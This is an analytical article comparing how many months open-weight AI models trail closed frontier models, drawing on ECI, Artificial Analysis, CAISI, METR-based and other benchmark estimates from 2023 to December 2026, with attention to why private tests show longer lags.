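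WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, gives the least favourable result for open-weight models. They took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, with Llama 3.1 405B, and neither version of R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* therefore tentatively concludes that the gap was not shrinking.

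### The rest of 2025

Llama 4 did not narrow the gap. In November 2024 TIME had written that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 as an open model, as was widely expected. Meta published the weights, but Llama 4 Maverick, released on 5 April 2025, scored 133.52 on the ECI, below both o1-preview and the V3 update that DeepSeek had published twelve days earlier.

From then on the leading open-weight models were mostly Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B appeared at the end of April with an ECI score of 135.50, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed 229 days (seven and a half months) earlier. Qwen3 was also slightly behind DeepSeek's updated V3. Alibaba's reasoning version, released in July, was much closer, at 3.3 months behind o3 in a later edition of the index.

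In September 2025 CAISI published its own tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models. In December CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in some of CAISI's tests.

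| Test | GPT-5 (Aug) | Claude Opus 4 (May) | gpt-oss (Aug) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov) | DeepSeek V3.1 (Aug) | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
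| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

Open-weight models improved a lot within the year. R1 solved a quarter of the software tasks, and Kimi K2 Thinking solved more than half. Their distance from the best closed models varied by skill. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, which was three months older, on one mathematics contest. On the software test and both hacking tests, it still scored below Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released five and a half months earlier, so it trailed by more than that in those skills. Scores on the knowledge test were close together, and even R1 was within three points of the best.

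CAISI published the DeepSeek results with a statement from the US Commerce Secretary that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The table supports this on hacking, where V3.1 was at least 30 percentage points behind the best American model. The gap was 12 points in software, 14 on one of the mathematics contests, and less than eight on the other three tests.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is hard to place. It beat Claude Opus 4, released 75 days earlier, on one hacking test and both mathematics tests, but trailed it by 24 points in software. Epoch AI had too few results to give it an ECI score in October. Kimi K2 Thinking is also hard to place, because indexes ranked it quite differently. According to Understanding AI, Artificial Analysis placed it above every model from outside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On the ECI, it ranked 14th overall and second among open-weight models.

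The table below lists the matches for each release where somebody tested both models. Each ECI lag starts from the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

| Open-weight model | Release | Closed model matched, and lag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | None; well below GPT-3.5 Turbo (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | GPT-4o, 71 days (Raschka); GPT-4, 16 months (Epoch AI, as reported by TIME) |
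| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini, 3.4 months (ECI); GPT-4o, 7.5 months (Cloutier and colleagues); Claude 3 Opus, 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, about one month (ECI); o1-preview, 4.3 months (Raschka) |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | o1-mini, 7.5 months (ECI) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3, 3.3 months (ECI) |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 in mathematics, 2.5 months; no match in software (CAISI) |
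| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 3 months; over 5.5 months behind in software and hacking (CAISI) |

### Averages, peaks and eras

Several researchers have tried to estimate a trend from these releases. In the best-known estimate, dated 30 October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months (given as three in the headline), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

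Comparing this figure with the one-year estimate of 2024 doesn't show that the lag fell by three quarters in a year, though people often conclude that it did. The newer figure covers January 2023 to October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*), so it includes all of the 16 months that Llama 3.1 405B took to match GPT-4. Epoch AI had also switched from separate benchmarks to a combined index and begun to count near misses as matches. A single average over almost three years also can't show whether the lag was rising or falling.

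The average also doesn't describe the gap at the time Epoch AI published it, because it leaves out the many score levels that no open-weight model had yet reached. The best open-weight score was 139.63, for the revised R1, while GPT-5 scored 150. The first closed model to score above R1 was o1, from December 2024. Measured back to o1's release, the lag on 30 October 2025 was more than ten months. Epoch AI correctly warned that the current gap looked larger than it was, because newer open-weight models had too few test results. With the score that Alibaba's July model later received, the lag on 30 October falls to six and a half months at most, which is still about twice the average.

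yaroslavvb's chart of the Artificial Analysis index has a clear downward trend. The lag peaks at 9.8 months with V3 and then falls to between 2 and 3.5 months, with a low of 2.2 months when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. The chart includes 23 of the 324 open models on the index, those that beat every earlier open-weight model. Each point is therefore a launch-day low, and the waits between launches don't appear. The size of the fall depends heavily on V3, the model whose lag is three times as long on this index as on the ECI.

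The trend also weakens when the lag is measured on individual benchmarks instead of the single index. Doubleword's *Prediction* repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

Cloutier and colleagues object to any continuous line of this kind. Developers write a benchmark to distinguish the models of their own day, and other developers train towards it until everyone scores highly and it can no longer separate new models. Older models, meanwhile, all score near zero on newer tests. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer) and use different tests for each. The tests for the agent era cover command-line work, web research, software engineering and banking. They chose newer tests to limit how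 much the models could have memorised.

In each era, by their account, a closed developer jumps ahead, then the others work out how and catch up. They measure the lag as the time open-weight models take to match the era's first closed model, which was eight and a half months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the lag halves with each era, which implies about 17 months for the first one, between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B.

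Cloutier and colleagues make a strong case for separate tests, but the halving they report is less secure. It rests on three eras, and the lag halves in the last step only if the agent era starts with Claude Opus 4.5. They chose that model because it worked so reliably in practice, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the lag falls by less than a third. Their lag for the first era also looks too long. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores just under 120 on the ECI, and DeepSeek-V2 had already reached 125 in May 2024, eleven weeks before Llama 3.1 405B. They also rescale the scores in every era, so R1's 12.1-point gap to o1 cannot be compared with Llama 2's 35.8-point gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

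They address one good objection, that closed developers may now spend longer on safety testing, so public release dates understate their lead by more than before. They point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Anthropic's Mythos, the delay before a public version was about 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. If those two cases are typical, measuring from the end of training would make the early lag longer and the narrowing larger.

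### How much of the narrowing holds

The strongest evidence is for a shrinking lag between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. Llama 2 was far behind the frontier in 2023, and open-weight models took 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4. They took four to nine months to match o1-preview on most measures. The exception is WeirdML, where the lag was more than a year for GPT-4 and at least 11 months for the first reasoning models.

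Evidence for further narrowing after January 2025 is much weaker. On the ECI, if near misses don't count, the lag fell from 16 months for GPT-4's level to a little over five months for the 140 points o1 had reached, then rose to more than eight months for GPT-5's 150 points. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Interconnects describes a steady gap of about six months.

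Part of the earlier fall in the lag came from the closed frontier speeding up. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That speedup would nearly halve the lag even if the score gap between open-weight and closed models stayed the same.

Open-weight models do not appear to have gotten closer to the best closed models in score. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was two ECI points behind the best closed model. DeepSeek V3 was eight points behind in December, and R1 cut the gap to about four in January 2025. By the end of October 2025 the gap was ten points, though missing test results account for some of it. After GPT-4, open-weight developers reached each new level sooner than they had before, but the score gap rose and fell with each launch.

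## How far behind are open-weight models at the end of 2026?

Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about two to about eight months. In the most recent one, from 3 December, the best open-weight model is three months behind the closed frontier. The table lists the main estimates by date, including some for narrow skills.

| Date in 2026 | Who measured | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
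|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | Overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| 29 May | Epoch AI | ECI, average from 1 January to 28 May | The best on each day | 4 months (6 if near misses don't count) |
| 17 June | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| 8 July | CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July | UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
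| 15 September | Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | A trend line through several | 4.4 months |
| 23 September | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Several | About 7 months |
| 16 October | Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| 3 December | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
| 3 December | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |

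### January to June

Epoch AI's latest estimate of the lag in general capability is still four months, since its later estimates cover only hacking and the furniture test. Open models trail by an average of 8 ECI points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so closed models took about twice the estimated four-month lag to improve by that much. This is a reason to prefer Epoch AI's six-month estimate, which doesn't count near misses as matches.

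The average also leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April and had no ECI score when Epoch AI did the calculation. If it had scored above Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time, the lag would have been shorter, but only for the last five weeks of a 21-week period.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, too late for Epoch AI's average. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point and estimated its lag at about six months, while yaroslavvb estimated 3.4 months. Z.ai suggested a smaller gap in coding, placing GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7, released two months earlier, and Opus 4.8.

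CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old, on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On three mathematics contests, it scored between 95% and 99%, about the same as every other model CAISI listed. Tests that all the leading models nearly max out do little to separate them, so CAISI's overall result depends mostly on the harder tests.

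CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests so it could measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on and sometimes refuse hacking tasks, so GLM-5.2 may be a little less than six months behind them, at least in hacking.

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence that the lag is narrowing, because CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, a weak area for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from its tests of GLM-5.2.

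### Kimi K3 and the claim of "weeks"

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and published its weights later that month. On 17 July Artificial Analysis (2026) put it within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, at about a third of the cost per task. A month earlier GLM-5.2 had been nine points behind Fable 5 on that index.

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 also topped Arena's coding ranking within hours, the first Chinese model to do so. Its predecessor had ranked 18th in front-end coding, and Kimi rose from 38th to 9th on a general text ranking, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. In Moonshot's comparisons, K3 came first or second on most of six coding benchmarks.

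*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". That estimate would follow if Kimi K3 were as capable as Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

But Kimi K3 scored below Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Raschka, who requires an equal or higher score for a match, puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on the day its weights came out. He doesn't name the closed model, but 95 days before late July is late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The lag was five weeks or three months, depending on whether a score a few points lower counts as a match.

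The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that even three months was too short. He put the model at least four months behind, with six as his median guess, for several reasons:

- He expected Kimi K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.
- Its scores all came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more text per task than Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
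- Its preliminary, unofficial ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.
- At 2.8 trillion weights it was the largest open-weight model so far, which explained many of its gains, and he expected it to be a while before Moonshot could make another such jump in size.

His six-month estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. The ECI score is the best evidence on his list, because a model that had cut the lag from months to weeks should have scored well above the trend. Kimi K3's performance was also uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it was far behind the frontier in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking.

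The claim that open-weight models were weeks behind was therefore probably wrong for general capability. It was closer to the truth for front-end coding, where users in blind comparisons preferred Kimi K3's work to that of every closed model.

### Mozilla's four months

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, updated its report on open-source AI on 15 September, using data up to 1 September. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate uses data from METR, a research non-profit that rates each model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

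Mozilla fitted separate trend lines to closed and open-weight models. It calculates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models, so the lag shrinks by 1.6 months with each doubling. If the lag is 4.4 months for eight-hour tasks, it is 6.0 months for four-hour tasks and about 3.5 months for twelve-hour tasks. Mozilla puts closed models at 8 to 12 hours, so its 4.4-month figure applies only around that range.

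The result agrees less closely with Epoch AI's estimate of four months than Tom's Hardware suggests, because Epoch AI's figure covers an earlier period and counts near misses as matches. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, though METR made the underlying measurements.

The report compares models as hosted services, but people who want to run one privately may be limited by their hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. For people limited to that hardware, the lag is longer than four months.

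### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo

Only the 3 December estimate in the table includes November's closed models. Raschka used the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its Intelligence Index, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. The Progress Index came out in late October, and its design follows the ECI, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

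Raschka concludes that several flagship open-weight releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five releases don't show a trend. The two shortest lags are more than two years apart, and the longest is the most recent.

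Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly a lag measured at launch goes out of date. It scores 337 on the Progress Index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot offered the model through its own service from 23 October, 52 days later, and published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

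Moonshot took 52 days to offer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reached the level of an American closed model, and 64 days to publish its weights. EconoTimes reported that the model reached that level "within 93 days", but that figure wrongly includes the 29 days between the release of the weights and Raschka's article.

Amazon Ergo, whose weights were published on 1 December, is the best American open-weight model on the index. It scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June. On 3 December Ergo was therefore 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. An organisation that wants an open-weight model but will not use a Chinese one is about six months behind.

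The score gaps differ much more than the lags. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 14-point lead over Ergo corresponds to 84 days, while Claude Fable 5.2's 31-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro corresponds to 93 days. The closed frontier seems to have risen about twice as fast in the autumn as in the summer. At the summer's pace, a 31-point gain would have taken about six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is therefore short partly because closed models have improved so fast since September, and that short lag doesn't mean open-weight developers will match Fable 5.2 by early March.

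### Scores against the closed models of November

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends heavily on one release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* listed eleven other entries with Progress Index scores between 318 and 327, all from Chinese developers. GLM-5.3 scored 323. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model would match or slightly exceed Ergo, and the lag behind closed models would probably be closer to six months than three.

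Small revisions to the scores could also change the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 341 points on that list and 337 in Raschka's article two weeks later. If Claude Fable 5.1 scores less than 341, using the earlier figure would match Kimi K3.1 Pro with a later closed model and shorten its lag.

The gap is much wider on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis rebuilt in late October with more private tests. The table combines mid-November scores for open-weight models from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* with scores for three closed models.

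| Model | Access | Intelligence Index (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight | 26 |

Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 19 points behind Fable 5.2. The gap of 11 to 12 points that EconoTimes gave in December matches Kimi's distance from Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in late October, rather than from Fable 5.2. Every open-weight model in the table except Kimi K3.1 Pro scores below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models. Mistral Large 4, the leading European open-weight model in the table, is 20 points behind Kimi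 K3.1 Pro and 39 behind Fable 5.2.

The new version is too recent to convert these gaps into months with any confidence, but its separate tests show that Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is uneven. When the index came out, the model had the highest score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real software projects, it and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both solved about 26%. But IT之家 reports that it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of scientific work, it scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

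The overall gap therefore depends on how much each test counts. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology, so a 31-point difference on it adds 3.1 points to the gap. That is about a quarter of the 12 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5.

### The rule and the tests

Estimates of the lag differ because researchers calculate it differently and use different tests. Nobody has applied every calculation method to every set of tests, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much of the spread comes from each. But some pairs of estimates differ mainly in the method or mainly in the tests.

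| What stays the same | What changes | Lags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI scores, January to May (Epoch AI) | Rule: near misses count, or don't | 4 and 6 months | 2 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index (Raschka) | Rule: lag at release, or on 3 December | 2.1 and 3.1 months | 1 month |
| Kimi K2.6 on the ECI | Rule: look back from Kimi K2.6, or forward from GPT-5 | 5.0 and 8.4 months | 3.4 months |
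| GLM-5.2 at release | Tests: Artificial Analysis's, or CAISI's | 3.4 and 6.1 months | 2.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro at release | Tests: Artificial Analysis's, or CAISI's | 2.2 and about 8 months | Almost 6 months |
| Model scores on 17 benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Tests: public, or private | 4–6 and 8–10 months | About 4 months |

Changing the rule moves the lag by one to three and a half months, and changing the tests moves it by about three to six, so the tests probably account for more of the spread. The comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tests, because CAISI and yaroslavvb also use different rules. But a difference in rules would have to be unusually large to explain a six-month difference in the lag.

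The rule matters most for the estimates in the middle of the range. Epoch AI's estimate of four months rises to six, matching CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, when Epoch AI requires a higher score. Cloutier and colleagues also got six months for GLM-5.2 using their own tests. The choice of tests has the most effect at the extremes, where the same DeepSeek model can be two or eight months behind depending on the tests used.

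Raschka's rule is fairly strict, because a near miss doesn't count and he reports the lag on 3 December as well as at launch. If his three-month estimate is too short, the tests behind the Progress Index are a likelier cause than his rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably be further behind on CAISI's tests, as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both were. If its lag grew by as much as theirs did, it would be about six to nine months behind.

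## Why do private tests show a longer lag than public ones?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and two very different estimates of its lag appeared within about a week. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI published its own evaluation on 1 May and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

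Using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb also puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, so DeepSeek's figure wasn't just advertising. V4 Pro scored 52 on that index in April, against 60 for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). But most of the index's tests were public, so any developer could study the questions and perhaps train on them. CAISI's suite included private benchmarks, whose owners don't publish the tasks or the answers.

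### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI's table of results has nine benchmarks. The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
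| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

The longer lag comes almost entirely from the tests in the first three rows, where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points. On the other six, it leads by an average of just under one point, which is consistent with DeepSeek's own comparison.

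CAISI describes two of those three tests, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, as held out and uncontaminated. CAISI built PortBench itself. ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and "semi-private" means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the puzzles in that set.

The third test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, isn't private in the same way. CAISI assembled it from 285 difficult hacking exercises on a training platform that Arizona State University developed. A developer could have trained a model on that platform, so secrecy alone can't explain V4 Pro's low score. The score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the exercises and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

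Some of the contrast arises because the mathematics contests are too easy to separate these models. But SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience are hard enough to show a gap, and the gap there is still small. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.3 times on FrontierScience, compared with 4.4 to 5.2 times on the first three tests.

The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed OpenAI model that CAISI included as a price comparison, are a reason to be careful about concluding that DeepSeek trained its open-weight V4 Pro to do well on public tests. CAISI rates GPT-5.4 mini slightly below V4 Pro overall, and the two models trail GPT-5.5 in almost the same pattern. GPT-5.4 mini is behind by 37 points on PortBench and 39 on the hacking test, but by only 7 on average on the six tests at the bottom of the table. V4 Pro is behind by 34, 39 and 4.

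OpenAI may also have tuned its small model to public tests, or PortBench and the hacking exercises may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, whoever made them. Either way, the pattern in CAISI's table isn't unique to open-weight models, and by itself it is weak evidence that DeepSeek gamed any tests.

### Objections to CAISI's method

One criticism is that a US government agency found American models ahead partly on tests that only it can run. A tester who overlooks faults in how some models run, but not others, could unintentionally skew the result.

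CAISI committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick tests after seeing the scores. It ran V4 Pro on its own rented hardware with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was working properly. V4 Pro also did well on the public tests CAISI ran, which would be odd if CAISI had set it up badly. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent foundation, whose official scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are about six points higher than CAISI's, so CAISI's scoring doesn't inflate the American models' scores.

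Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, and when CAISI published the V4 Pro results, it had promised a full description of the test but not yet released one. The check on GPQA-Diamond also gives little evidence about the tests where V4 Pro did badly, because a model answers each GPQA question in one go. In PortBench and the hacking test, the model works as an agent, running commands and reacting to the results over many steps.

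CAISI ran every model in the same basic agent program, with a limit of one million weighted tokens (units of text, adjusted for type) per task on PortBench and the hacking test. These equal conditions don't guarantee that each model performed at its best. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in set-up. The generic agent program may have lowered the scores of DeepSeek's model more than those of OpenAI's, or less.

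A more serious problem with the eight-month figure is that CAISI weighted all five domains equally. Someone who cares mostly about science and mathematics could reasonably say V4 Pro was two months behind.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarise CAISI's result as a growing lag. One evaluation with a disputed weighting can't establish that, but the study of 17 benchmarks also suggests that the lag is growing.

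### The study of 17 benchmarks

The estimates of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones come from that 2026 study, which covers eight private and nine public benchmarks. Each of its about 110 data points is a score level that an open-weight model reached after a closed one. In both groups, the lag has grown since its low point around the release of DeepSeek-R1. The two groups have no tests in common, so a flaw in one test can't have produced both trends.

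These lags are long partly because of how the researchers count. When a new open-weight model passes several score levels at once, each level can add a data point, including low levels that closed models passed long ago. Kimi K2.5, for example, produced a lag of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, though the researchers say it was closer to the frontier than that. The counting method affects private and public tests alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

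The comparison between public and private tests is also partly a comparison between scores that developers chose to publish and scores that someone else measured. Much of the data from 2023 and 2024 consists of scores that developers reported for their own models, which they usually can't do on a private test. The researchers' audit found that a single independent tester had run every model in a comparable way on only six of the 17 benchmarks. On four of the public benchmarks (GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench), the scores come largely from developers or from outsiders who submitted results.

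Private tests also have more missing results. Anyone can run a public test on the day a model comes out, but a private test has to wait until its owner runs it. A missing result for an open-weight model can make the measured lag too long, so the researchers dropped the levels where they thought this had happened. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these decisions, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to restore a level that Claude had rejected. They explain their reasons and publish the data, but another team could easily have chosen a somewhat different set of levels.

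Some of the eight tests are also not fully private. Both versions of ARC-AGI use the semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize has sent to closed models through their developers' servers. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that makes up two more of the eight. Any advantage from this would help closed models pass each level earlier, making the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

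Finally, private tests tend to cover different skills. When the researchers grouped the benchmarks by skill, the lag was clearly longer for reasoning than for the other categories, but all three reasoning tests were private. The data can't show whether open-weight models did badly on them because the questions were unpublished or because the models are worse at that kind of reasoning.

### Artificial Analysis rebuilds its index

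Artificial Analysis has moved its Intelligence Index towards private tests for much the same reason that CAISI built PortBench. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the index's share of held-out material to 40%, to make it harder for developers to game. Version 5, released on 27 October, puts 60% of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are private (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

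The score gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 was the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro the best open one. Moonshot didn't publish Kimi's weights until a week after version 5 came out, so strictly the gap was 26 points until then, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied as the best open models at 32 points.

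The scores on the separate tests don't really support IT之家's explanation of the wider gap, which is that private questions corrected the scores by removing gains developers had made by optimising for public ones. The table below shows how many index points each test contributes to the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, calculated by multiplying the gap on that test by the test's weight.

| Test | Questions or answers | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
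|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 15% | 46 | 25.5 | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Private | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 points |
| The other five tests | Mostly private | 50% | – | – | About half a point in total |

Two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, make up a quarter of the index but account for more than half of the 12-point gap. Terminal-Bench-Science has agents carry out scientific research tasks on a computer. Anyone could have trained on these tests, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro is furthest behind on them.

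The share of private material also changed less than the headline suggests. By the weights Artificial Analysis lists for each version, held-out tests already made up 45% of version 4.3. The increase to 60% corresponds to FrontierCode 2.0, which accounts for about three points of the gap. Most of the rest of the gap comes from harder tests rather than additional private ones.

The last row of the table may understate the lag on private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, will have offset some of what it lost on the private tests in that row. Artificial Analysis also compresses the scores on AA-Briefcase, its private test of office work. A lead of 100 rating points there is worth only 0.75 index points, so a moderate lag in office work would barely affect the index.

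Harder tests can also widen a score gap without any change in the models. Of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 is 16 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If both models solved all 30 dropped problems, the gap on the full set would be about nine points. So the increase from 3 points to 12 is not evidence that the lag in months quadrupled, or even that it grew.

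### Contamination, tuning and narrower training

Three explanations would make the lag on public tests too short. They are easy to run together, but they predict different things.

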